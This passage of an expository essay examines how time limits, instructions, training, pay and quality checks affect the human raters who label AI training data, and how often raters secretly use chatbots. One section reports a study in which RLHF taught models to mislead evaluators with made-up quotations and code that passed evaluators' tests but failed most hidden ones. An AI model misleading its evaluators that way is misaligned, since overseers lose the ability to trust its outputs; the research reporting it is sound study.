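The raters at the two vendors behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* judged different prompts, so comparing the vendors can't isolate the effect of the workplace. In an experiment, researchers give similar people the same items, change one condition, such as the time limit, and check the judgements against an answer key. If they assign people to conditions at random, a difference too large to be due to chance comes from the condition they changed.

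The need for an answer key limits which tasks researchers can use. They can easily establish in advance which photographs show a dog, but it is hard to establish which of two good chatbot answers is better. Many of these experiments therefore give short tasks to crowdworkers instead of having a vendor's raters judge long answers. Whether the results apply to that work depends on exactly what the participants had to do.

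### Judgements in a tenth of a second

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) gave workers less time for each judgement than any vendor would. They wanted cheap labels for large collections of data, and thought that MTurk workers were slow because clients punished every mistake. So they told workers that nobody could catch everything, and showed them a stream of pictures for a tenth of a second each. Workers pressed the space bar when they saw a particular thing, such as a dog. People take about 0.4 seconds to react, and several more pictures had gone by in that time, so software estimated which picture each keypress was for. Every worker saw the pictures in a different random order, and the software combined the responses of five workers.

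For comparison, three workers per picture did the same task at their own pace, taking 1.7 seconds on average. Precision, the share of marked pictures that really showed the subject, averaged 97% for both methods across three subjects. Recall, the share of the subject's pictures that workers found, averaged 96% at the workers' own pace and 81% at the faster pace. Each subject appeared in 500 of 10,000 pictures, so the unhurried workers missed about 20 pictures per subject and the hurried workers about 95.

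Tasks with text gave similar results:

| Task | Time per item, own pace | Time per item, hurried | Recall, own pace | Recall, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding pictures of a subject | 1.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 96% | 81% |
| Finding positive tweets | 4.25 seconds | 0.25 seconds | 97% | 84% |
| Finding synonyms | 6.23 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 94% | 86% |
| Finding articles on a topic | 14.33 seconds | 2 seconds | 94% | 81% |

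Precision stayed within about one percentage point in every row, which is to be expected because the researchers set the speed for each task by shortening the display until precision began to suffer. The display times are more informative. The articles averaged 105 words, too many to read in two seconds, but a worker looking for articles about housing only has to notice a word or two that indicates the topic.

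Hurrying lowered recall more when the subject was harder to recognise. Recall fell from 99% to 94% for dogs, but from 89% to 74% for people eating breakfast, because some workers reacted to bowls of cereal and others to eggs. Assigning ten hurried workers to each picture raised recall to 96%, and the work still took only about a fifth of the usual time.

When the researchers reversed the question and asked workers to press the key for pictures without a dog, recall at a tenth of a second per picture was only 31%. They had to show each picture for half a second to raise it to 90%. Krishna and colleagues explain that a dog catches the eye, whereas making sure there is no dog means looking over the whole picture. Fact-checking is similar to looking for pictures without a dog, because one false claim is enough to fail an answer, so a rater has to check every claim before passing it.

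### Half a minute for a news article

Judging whether a document is relevant to a search is closer to the work that Kirn Gill II does for Google through Telus. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) tested time limits on this task in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*. They reported that the limits did no harm and even improved the judgements, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. The full figures, in Maddalena's doctoral thesis *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, support the claim that limits did no harm better than the claim that they improved the judgements.

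The researchers ran four experiments with American and Indian workers on the platform CrowdFlower. Workers read a search topic and then graded news articles on a four-step scale from not relevant to highly relevant. The answer key came from six master's students of information studies who had graded the same articles for an earlier project. The researchers combined the workers' grades for each article by majority vote and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the key.

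In the first experiment, workers judged 40 articles with no time limit. Half of the Americans' judgements took 13 seconds or less, and three-quarters took 27 seconds or less. Judgements that took between about 5 and 25 seconds agreed best with the key. Workers may have slowed down because an article was confusing or because they were doing something else, so this result doesn't show that extra time made the slower judgements worse.

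The second experiment set limits of 30, 15, 7 and 3 seconds, after which the article disappeared. The Americans' kappas were 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39 respectively. Every worker went through the limits in that order and was still getting used to the topic during the 30-second articles, which may explain the low score at that limit. Three seconds was too short for both the Americans and the Indians, and workers usually answered after the article had disappeared.

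The third experiment reused the original 40 articles and gave each worker a single time limit throughout, which makes it the fairest test of a deadline. A 15-second limit made almost no difference to kappa. The American workers' kappa was 0.49 with the limit and 0.50 without one, and the Indian workers' was 0.50 with the limit and 0.47 without one.

The fourth experiment concerned a fixed budget. The researchers treated the cost of a set of judgements, *c*, as

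$$c = t \times j \times n \times r$$

where *t* is the time per judgement, *j* the number of judgements per article, *n* the number of articles and *r* the rate of pay. If the budget, the articles and the pay stay the same, halving the time per judgement pays for twice as many judgements. The researchers bought 150 seconds of attention per article and divided it in ten ways, from 25 workers at 6 seconds each to three workers at 50 seconds. For the Americans, kappa was 0.54 with 25 workers at 6 seconds, 0.61 with five workers at 30 seconds, and 0.48 with three workers at 50 seconds. The results in between jump about (0.60 at 21.5 seconds, then 0.54 at 25), so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. But a crowd of people who each glanced at an article for six seconds did at least as well as three people who had 50 seconds each.

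The claim that limits improve quality rests mainly on the score of 0.61, which is well above the 0.50 that the Americans scored without a limit, also with five workers per article. However, the fourth experiment changed the rule as well as the time, requiring workers to look at the article for the full 30 seconds. About three-quarters of the unlimited judgements had taken less time than that, so the rule made most workers slow down. The improvement may well have come from preventing haste. Under an AET, by contrast, a rater can always finish early and has a financial reason to.

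When the researchers used three workers at every setting, agreement rose with viewing time up to about 30 seconds and then levelled off. Workers agreed least with the key on articles about two technical subjects, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light. Maddalena suggests that timed judgements may suit general topics better.

*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) later supported the finding that short limits do little harm to relevance judgements. Its 60 participants judged either full documents or short summaries within 15, 30 or 60 seconds. A 15-second limit made them faster without significantly lowering the quality of their judgements, and so did replacing the documents with summaries. With 60 participants, the study could have missed a small loss in quality. Participants found summaries with a 60-second limit the easiest and most pleasant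 of the six conditions. A client who needs quicker relevance ratings could therefore shorten the text instead of the deadline. This would not work for fact-checking, because the summary might leave out the false claim.

### Three minutes and a more persuasive model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a task much more like that of a rater who checks a chatbot's answers. They recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork, and showed them a long passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers. Participants had three minutes to decide which answer was right, the same time some of Bard's raters had to audit an answer. Ten university students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by a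 model was correct, and could run their own tests.

The researchers kept the time limits the same throughout and varied the model. Evaluators saw answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the passage questions, the researchers based RLHF on human verdicts on arguments of the same kind and on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models. For programs, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly relied on two or three simple tests in a trial.

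| Task and basis for RLHF | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators believed them more often. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF than before. They tried at least as hard as before. On the passage questions they used the full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540).

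After RLHF, the model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it used made-up quotations full of statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of the figures. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of these tests. One passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

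Given the same three minutes, raters made errors at very different rates with different models. If a vendor sets an AET using one model's answers, it may therefore be too short for the next model's answers, even if they are no longer and no more technical. Raters might not notice that they were making more mistakes, because the kind of task and the timer would be the same.

Wen and colleagues did not test a longer time limit, so they do not show that one would have prevented the errors. There are some reasons to think it would have helped. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators therefore had to search for the relevant part and could miss it. The people who produced the answer key had no time limit, so readers could answer the questions when they had long enough. But those readers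 did not see a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, and three to five of them settled each question together.

Giving more time to the people who supply training data might not have been enough either. The judgements behind the first row came from an earlier study that told people to do their best and set no time limit, yet RLHF on them still produced a model that misled people. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models only for correct answers, evaluators accepted far fewer wrong ones. Deadlines may make human judgements easier to exploit, but this experiment suggests that models can also learn to exploit weaknesses in careful judgements.

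The evaluators were better prepared than many raters. The researchers had hired 45 people for the passage questions and dropped ten after a training round, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. They paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which at three minutes each comes to $60 or $30 an hour. The evaluators were still wrong about 42% of the time before RLHF. The models were small and dated from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

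### Changing the instructions

Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, tested seven common pieces of advice for writing instructions. The advice was to use bullet points, define what each answer means, specify the answer's format, name the tools to use, give examples, explain what would lead to rejection, and make sure that every question can be answered whatever the answers to the others. They wrote eight versions of the instructions for one MTurk task, in which workers extracted information from a picture and had to meet certain conditions, such as shortening a web address. The control version broke all seven rules, and each of the others followed only one. Fifteen workers did each version, 120 in all.

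No version of the instructions produced significantly more accurate work than the control, but the experiment was too small to show that clearer instructions make little difference. With 15 workers per version, accuracy had to change by 32 percentage points to count as significant. The version that named the tools differed from the control by 30 points, and the version with examples by 20. Improvements of that size would be valuable to a vendor.

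Workers whose version gave examples or named the tools to use were significantly more accurate than those whose version only made sure that every question could be answered. Wu and Quinn attribute this to the web addresses, which many workers forgot to shorten. Both of the more successful versions covered that step. (Wu and Quinn also report a significant difference between naming the tools and explaining rejections, but it doesn't fit the differences they give between those versions and the control.) General tidying, such as adding bullet points, changed accuracy by only about three points.

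The experiment is also weak evidence about good instructions, because every version broke six or all seven of the rules. A client who followed all the advice might see a much larger gain, or might find that some of the rules conflict. Explaining the grounds for rejection lengthened the instructions to 199 words, from an average of about 91, and the share of workers who accepted the task after seeing it fell by 45 percentage points. The researchers attribute the fall to length, although the mention of rejection may also have put workers off. Raters at a vendor often can't turn down a task for having long guidelines, but they can skim the guidelines.

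Workers may also not notice a gap in the instructions until they start the task. In a separate part of the study, MTurk workers looked at screenshots of 135 real tasks without having to do them. They mostly found the tasks clear, with average scores of about four out of five for vocabulary, order and the description of the data wanted. A screenshot would not reveal the problems described by the contractor at Digitive, who said that raters got no clarification until they were halfway through. Wu and Quinn also suspect that clients who write poor instructions get poor results and leave the site, so the tasks that remain are better than average.

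### A few minutes of training

Raters often say they had little training, but one experiment suggests that a short course can achieve little. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, by Clark, August and colleagues, reports a study that first asked 780 MTurk workers to tell texts by people from texts by GPT-2 or GPT-3, two OpenAI models from before ChatGPT. Each worker read five stories, five local news articles or five recipes. Workers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% of the time with GPT-3, where they did no better than guessing.

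The workers' explanations help to account for this. The researchers sorted the reasons in 150 responses and found that 47% concerned form, such as spelling or tone, while 25% concerned what the text said. Fluent models rarely make spelling mistakes, so workers were relying on features that did little to distinguish machine text from human text. They also disagreed about whether the same kind of error pointed to a machine or a person.

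Another 1,170 workers received one of three kinds of training before judging whether texts were written by a person or by GPT-3. The first group read instructions that told them to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. They were right 52% of the time. The second group practised on three texts, seeing the right answer and a short explanation after each guess, and were right 55% of the time. The third group compared three pairs of texts, each with one by a person and one by GPT-3, and were right 53% of the time. Only practice on single texts produced a significant improvement overall, and that improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately.

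Practice raised confidence more than accuracy. Workers gave a "definitely" verdict about 50% of the time without training and about 65% of the time after the practice texts, while accuracy rose by only five points. In the union survey, 64% of raters called their training at least moderately effective, but if training can raise confidence more than ability, such answers are weak evidence that it worked.

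Several features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about raters. Clark and colleagues did not randomly assign workers to training or no training, because the untrained workers had taken part in the earlier round. The training added at most six texts to read, which is much less than a course lasting several days. The task was also to guess who wrote a text, and someone who can't tell a GPT-3 recipe from a human one may still notice that it is missing an ingredient.

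Both this study and Wu and Quinn's suggest that concrete examples help more than general advice, though neither provides strong evidence. A vendor could test this by giving some new raters practice items with explained answers, then comparing their scores on check tasks with those of colleagues who had only the written guidelines.

Wen and colleagues chose raters who were used to close reading or to Python. These raters still made many mistakes, but without a group of novices for comparison, we can't tell how much their experience helped. The researchers recommend repeating the test with more and less capable people. In the relevance experiments, the weak results on carbon monoxide and ultraviolet light fit the idea that subject knowledge matters, but those topics also had stricter definitions of relevance.

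### Pay and strain

Raters often blame low pay for poor work. In *Crowdsourcing Document Relevance Assessment with Mechanical Turk*, Grady and Lease (2010) varied pay, bonuses and the wording of the task, and measured the accuracy, cost and speed of relevance judgements. Wu and Quinn describe the results as largely inconclusive.

The way a client pays raters may matter as much as the amount. The evaluators of passages and programs earned more for correct verdicts, which gave them a reason to take their time. On average, those judging passages used all the time they had, and those judging programs used most of it. CrowdFlower workers who ran out of time could no longer see the article but could still grade it. Outlier's raters could lose their whole payment when time ran out, which gave them a reason to stop well before the limit. An experiment that only shortens how long raters can see the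 text could therefore underestimate the effect of the same time limit at a vendor.

Krishna and colleagues also measured strain by giving NASA's standard workload questionnaire to 100 workers who had gone at their own pace and 100 who had watched the rapid streams. The average workload score was 58.5 in the first group and 62.4 in the second, and the scores for time pressure were 61.1 and 70.0. Neither difference was statistically significant. But each stream contained only 100 items and lasted between ten seconds and a little over three minutes, so the result doesn't apply to a rater in the tenth hour of a shift. The workers also knew that the researchers expected them to miss things, whereas the GlobalLogic raters had an accuracy target of 97%.

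### From short tasks to long answers

The experiments agree that more time improves accuracy only until a person has seen what they need to see. That takes less than two seconds for a picture of a dog and around 30 seconds for the subject of a news article, which usually becomes clear in the first few lines. On the long passages, people used all of their three minutes and were still wrong about two times in five. Shortening a time limit does little harm if people can still see what they need to, but can do a lot of harm if they can't.

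This helps to reconcile the experiments with the raters' complaints. A 15-second limit would probably not make raters less accurate at marking whether a search result is about the right kind of mercury. But it would be far too short for checking the batting averages of two cricketers, because the rater could not load the right page in that time.

Crowd experiments also rely on a remedy that works less well for long answers, which is to collect more judgements. Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer makes ten factual claims, one of them false, and that checking a claim takes a minute. A rater with ten minutes will find the error. A rater with five minutes checks half of the claims and has a 50% chance of finding it. If five hurried raters each check a random half, the chance that at least one of them finds the error is

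$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

so five quick checks look nearly as good as one thorough one, though they cost two and a half times as much. But raters don't check claims at random. Most people read from the top. If the false claim is the eighth, all five will run out of time before they reach it, and adding a hundred more raters will not help. Krishna and colleagues avoided this by showing the items to each worker in a different order, which kept the workers from all missing the same ones. A client could do something similar by assigning different parts of a long answer to different raters.

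The way a client combines the judgements matters too. In the example, a client who goes by majority vote needs at least three of the five raters to find the error, and the chance of that is only 50%, the same as for a single rater. One rater who finds a real mistake and four who miss it look like four reliable raters and a dissenter. A procedure like HelpSteer2's, which kept the three ratings that agreed most, could discard the only correct one. Majority voting works well when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, as with relevance, but after RLHF the evaluators of persuasive answers to passage questions accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones. At that rate a majority of five would accept about four-fifths of them:

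$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.67^{k}\,0.33^{5-k} \approx 0.8$$

This assumes that the raters err independently and that all the wrong answers are equally persuasive. Some answers will be more persuasive than others, so the true figure would differ.

The effect of time pressure is hard to detect in preference comparisons, because there is no answer key and a hurried rater may switch to a different standard, such as how thorough an answer looks. To measure the effect, researchers can plant a known error in one of two otherwise equal answers, or give raters the same pair twice, once with a short time limit and once with a long one.

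A vendor could run such an experiment cheaply, because it already has the raters, the timers and the check tasks. It could plant one false claim in each of a set of long answers and randomly assign raters a limit of five or ten minutes per answer. If raters found 60% of the errors with ten minutes and 50% with five, the vendor would need about 385 judgements under each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat more if each rater judged many answers. This would take about 96 hours if everyone used all the time, and cost less than $1,500 at $15 an hour, the median pay in the union survey.

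## Shortcuts raters take and the checks meant to catch them

Participants in the experiments on time limits judged the items themselves, but raters at work can save time by asking a chatbot which answer is better, or by clicking without reading either. Vendors try to catch both shortcuts with check tasks, reviewers and timers, but these checks also affect raters who are doing the work properly.

### Crowdworkers who use a language model

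The most careful measurements of AI use come from crowdworkers writing summaries. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. The researchers expected this to take four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, 44 workers produced 46 usable summaries. The instructions asked for high quality and did not mention AI.

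GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector for this one task. They used the original abstracts and 128 summaries from a study that predated ChatGPT as examples of human writing, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions as examples of AI writing. The new detector correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back from training.

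The detector estimated the probability that each of the 46 new summaries was AI text. The estimate was above 50% for 21 summaries (46%, 95% confidence interval 31% to 61%) and above 98% for 15 (33%, 95% confidence interval 20% to 45%). Both percentages are imprecise because there were so few summaries.

To check the detector, the researchers recorded workers' keystrokes and pasting. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the detector classed all five as human. This is weak evidence that the detector is accurate, because one that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still clear all five 13% of the time. The pasted summaries are more informative. Thirteen of them had little text in common with the abstract, which suggests that the workers had not just rearranged it, and the detector flagged ten of those thirteen.

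A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, gave a similar task to 161 people on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. They also trained their detector on summaries by GPT-4. Three ways of counting put language model use at 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%. The pasting records were again consistent with the detector's results, as it flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and only 9% of the others. The work dates from the summer of 2023, so 35% is not a current figure.

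The researchers then tested ways to prevent AI use with another 720 people, divided at random into nine groups of about 80. Some groups were asked directly not to use AI, some were asked indirectly by being told to use their own words, and some got no request. For each type of request, some workers saw the abstract as an image they couldn't copy, some couldn't paste, and some had no obstacle. The detector's estimate of AI use was 27.6% with no request or obstacle and 15.9% with the direct request and the image. The indirect request made almost no difference.

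Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. The researchers identified 31 people who had almost certainly used it, based on signs such as an impossibly quick finish or pasted traces of ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted it. A survey asking raters about their AI use would probably miss many users too.

The AI summaries were not worse in every respect. They kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones, and in the earlier study this measure had tracked people's judgements of quality. But they were also much more alike. That similarity would matter more in preference comparisons, where a developer wants to know what different people like. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people prefer answer A, but a third of raters copy a chatbot that always prefers B. The share of ratings for A is then

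$$\frac{2}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.4$$

so B appears to win. If the same third had tossed coins, A would still lead with about 57%.

Neither study shows how many raters do this. Summarising is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, but a rater comparing two short answers may save little time by pasting them and the prompt into a chatbot. A choice between two answers also leaves no text for a detector to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking at the pattern of answers instead. The client has a language model label the same items, then measures how far workers agree with one another beyond what those labels would explain. Workers who copy the model agree with one another only because they are giving its answers. The method needs no answer key, but it relies on agreement between workers, so it may undervalue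 someone whose taste is unusual.

Later figures vary too widely for a single rate to describe all crowdworkers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 people in total and found that the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. Asking people not to use AI and blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data.

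Clients often have to spot AI-written answers by reading them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports on the experiences of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-written ones. Most of the 44 cited a writing style that seemed like AI, while only five used automated detectors. Seventeen had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers. The 56 who had noticed none may have had honest workers or may have missed the signs.

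### Contractors removed from OpenAI projects

There are individual accounts of raters at AI companies using AI to do their work, but no estimate of how common this is. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the technology site 404 Media that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for using AI. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors, all anonymous because they weren't permitted to talk to the press. A contractor who admitted using AI gave him what they said was their termination letter, which referred to problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

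One of the three said that dismissals for AI use happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people had been caught. These remarks can't be turned into a rate. According to one document, the projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, and in a workforce that large, either fifty dismissals or a thousand could seem like a lot to a colleague.

The documents include rules for the contractors who review other people's work. Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the rules call unreliable, or any AI help, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very quick work, and they should judge the overall pattern rather than one clue. They must not tell a suspected contractor which clues they noticed, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

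The ban on detectors is reasonable given GPTZero's six out of ten, but reviewers may do no better. The untrained workers in Clark and colleagues' study could not tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. A reviewer who sees many pieces by the same contractor has more evidence, but someone who naturally writes quickly and likes dashes could still be suspected, and would find it hard to answer the charge if the reviewer kept the reasons secret.

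Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. It did not say how it confirms a case or how many people it has removed.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, claimed to choose answers at random or to pick the worst one on purpose to sabotage the model. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That doubt is fair for one person, since even if a tenth of all raters reversed their choices, a 60% preference for A would only fall to 58%. Nobody has checked the contractor's claim against their ratings, and it doesn't show how many others behave this way.

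### Whether deadlines are to blame

None of this evidence shows that raters turn to AI because they have too little time. The MTurk workers received a fixed sum per summary, so finishing sooner raised their hourly pay even if the deadline was generous. The contractor who lost their job told Cox that they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. The self-described saboteur mentioned feeling guilty at the start about doing this kind of work, but didn't mention running out of time.

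The Prolific results suggest that convenience matters. People who admitted using AI took 21.9% less time than those who did not. When the researchers made AI harder to use, fewer people used it, and it no longer saved a significant amount of time. Habit also seems to matter, because people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7 percentage points more likely to use it for the task. These results are as consistent with people avoiding tedious work as with people responding to time pressure.

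Saving time on a task doesn't always earn a rater more money, because the rater may then wait unpaid for the next one. In the union survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, according to CWA, the union's parent organisation.

One account, Andrew Lauzon's, does link AI use to time. He says GlobalLogic managers recommended that raters use Gemini to save time on research. A rule against AI would have forbidden this shortcut, even though it came from management.

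A vendor could test whether deadlines cause raters to use AI by randomly giving some raters five minutes for a task and others ten, then comparing how often they copy text from the task page or paste text into it. Xu and Malkin varied the length of their surveys, which doesn't test the effect of a shorter deadline.

### What each check can see

Time tracking records how long a task stays open and, with some software, what else is happening on the rater's computer. 凤凰网 reports that Katya had to accept monitoring software before her first project for Mercor. Such software could show a chatbot open in another window, but not one on the rater's phone. It also can't distinguish ten minutes of reading from two minutes of reading and eight away from the computer.

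A second rater can judge the same item independently, which exposes careless work if the item has a clear answer. Alternatively, a reviewer can read the first rater's work and decide whether to accept it. This costs less than a second full judgement, but a confident explanation may sway the reviewer, or the reviewer may know less about the subject than the rater. Check tasks are cheaper still, because the client prepares each answer once and can use it to test hundreds of raters.

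All of these can lead to a warning, retraining or suspension. Suspension protects the data from careless raters, but it is also the part of the system that worries raters most. Some in the union survey complained that nobody told them what they had done wrong. Whether suspensions improve the ratings depends on how often the checks flag raters who really are careless.

### Thirty check tasks and a 97% pass mark

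A GlobalLogic worker in the union survey mentioned a target of 97% accuracy. Suppose a vendor applies it to 30 check tasks. The number is an assumption, since the worker did not give one. A rater who gets 29 right scores 96.7% and fails, so the pass mark allows no errors at all. If a rater is right with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^{30}$$

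For a rater who is right 98% of the time, which is better than the target, this is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.545$$

or 54.5%. A rater who is right 90% of the time passes about 4% of the time. The test is therefore good at stopping weak raters, but it also fails nearly half of the good ones. If the vendor repeated it every week, a 98% rater would have only a 9% chance of passing four times in a row.

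Most of the raters who fail may be good ones, because good raters outnumber weaker ones. Suppose that in a team of 100, 90 raters are right 98% of the time and ten are right 90% of the time. On average, about 41 of the good raters and nearly ten of the weaker ones fail, so four out of five raters who fail have an overall accuracy above the target.

More check tasks would distinguish accurate raters from inaccurate ones more reliably. With 100 tasks, a 97% pass mark allows three errors, so a rater who is 98% accurate passes 86% of the time and one who is 90% accurate passes less than 1% of the time. But at five minutes each, 100 tasks take over eight hours, so a vendor would have to spread them over several weeks or accept a less certain result.

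The calculation also assumes that the answer key is right. If one of the client's 30 answers is wrong, a rater who never makes mistakes will always fail, because she can pass only by guessing the client's wrong answer.

### Asking the same rater twice

Check tasks work badly for preferences that have no right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares two other ways to test a rater, using a simple model of carelessness. On each item, the rater has probability η of being careful, in which case she chooses as a random member of the population would. Otherwise she tosses a coin. Because η is the same for every item, the model doesn't account for fatigue or differences in difficulty.

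In the first method, an expert judges some of the same items and the company counts how often the two agree. Suppose 70% of people would choose A on every pair, and the expert's choices follow the same split. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time:

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

A rater who is careful on 80% of items agrees 56.4% of the time. It would take several thousand comparisons to tell these two raters apart reliably. The paper's own calculations give lower numbers because they assume the tester knows the population's true preferences, but they still require 100 to 500 inspected items per rater on three of four public datasets, where most choices are close. If a rater produces 1,000 judgements a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of them, so it might make as much sense for the company to hire the expert to do the rating.

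The second method repeats some items and counts how often the rater gives the same answer. The paper assumes that even a careful rater sometimes wavers, and writes δ (delta) for the chance that her second answer is no better than a coin toss. The probability of a match is then

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

With δ at 0.02, a value the paper uses in some of its calculations, the always-careful rater gives the same answer to a repeated item 99% of the time, and the 80% rater does so 89% of the time. If the vendor repeats 30 items and flags raters with two or more mismatches, it will flag about 85% of the 80% raters and about 4% of the always-careful ones.

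This is a much better test if the assumptions hold. But the raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied often gave quite different scores to similar items, so 0.02 may be too low. At 0.2, the two match rates fall to 90% and 82%, and a careful rater would often fail the same test. Repeating items also catches only raters whose shortcut is random, because someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time.

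### Paying for care

Besides testing raters to find out who is careful, a company can use pay to encourage care. The same paper studies such incentives with a principal-agent model, a standard tool in economics for cases where one party pays another for effort it can't observe. The company announces a payment rule. The rater then chooses how careful to be, weighing the expected pay against the effort, and can turn the job down if she has a better option. The company sees only the results on *n* checked items.

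The model assumes that raters dislike uncertain pay, that each further step towards perfect care takes more effort than the last, and that better data benefits the company with diminishing returns. It fixes the number of items and has no deadline, so it can't show what happens when raters trade care against speed.

The paper compares paying a fixed bonus for passing a test with paying in proportion to the share of checked items that pass. Suppose there are 100 check tasks. The company could pay either $100 for getting at least 90 right or $1 for each right answer.

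| Rater's accuracy | Chance of getting at least 90 right | Average pay, pass or fail | Average pay, per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Over 99.9% | $100 | $98 |
| 95% | 98.9% | $99 | $95 |
| 90% | 58.3% | $58 | $90 |
| 80% | 0.6% | $1 | $80 |

The pass-or-fail rule mainly gives raters near the pass mark a reason to try harder. A rater who lets her accuracy slip from 98% to 95% loses about $1, and one at 80% would still fail if she tried slightly harder. Payment per right answer gives everyone the same reward for each extra point of accuracy.

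In the model, the company does worse than it would if it could see each rater's care directly, and the shortfall shrinks as it checks more items. For large *n*, the shortfall is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \quad \text{for pass-or-fail pay, and} \quad \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{for proportional pay.}$$

Going from 100 checked items to 400 would cut the shortfall to roughly 44% of its original size under the first rule and to 25% under the second. The paper also proves that no payment rule can shrink the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay. These results are derived for an idealised rater, not measured in real ones. If raters didn't mind uncertain pay at all, a suitable proportional rule would remove the shortfall however few items the company checked.

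Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the pass-or-fail model to other kinds of carelessness. The two papers share four authors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. In one version, a careless rater does not toss coins but becomes less sensitive to the difference between two answers. Her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores multiplied by a number θ (theta) between 0 and 1:

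$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

If the scores differ by 3, a fully careful rater (θ = 1) chooses the better answer 95% of the time, and a half-careful one (θ = 0.5) 82% of the time. If they differ by 1, the figures are 73% and 62%. This is closer to how a hurried person might behave, though it still doesn't include a rater who favours longer answers.

The company estimates each rater's care from her answers to check tasks and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The assumptions about pay and effort are much the same as before. If a rater's care were fixed, the uncertainty about whether she would pass would shrink very quickly as the company added check tasks. But a rater who knows the rule can reduce her effort until she is just above the pass mark, once the test is accurate enough that she no longer needs a safety margin. The uncertainty therefore shrinks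 much more slowly, at the same rate as for pass-or-fail pay in the first paper.

Liu and colleagues conclude that check tasks should have a clear answer and look like the ordinary work. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred, because raters can more easily exploit a small set. They tested check tasks on 90 people on Prolific who compared pairs of chatbot answers. Some check tasks were ordinary pairs with a clear winner, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". People who got every check task right were more accurate on the rest of the work than people who missed any, and the gap was larger with the ordinary pairs. This supports the advice to make check tasks look like ordinary work, since anyone who skims can spot an instruction to click the first option. The result shows that ordinary pairs were better at separating accurate raters from less accurate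 ones, but not that a bonus would make anyone more careful.

### Passing without taking care

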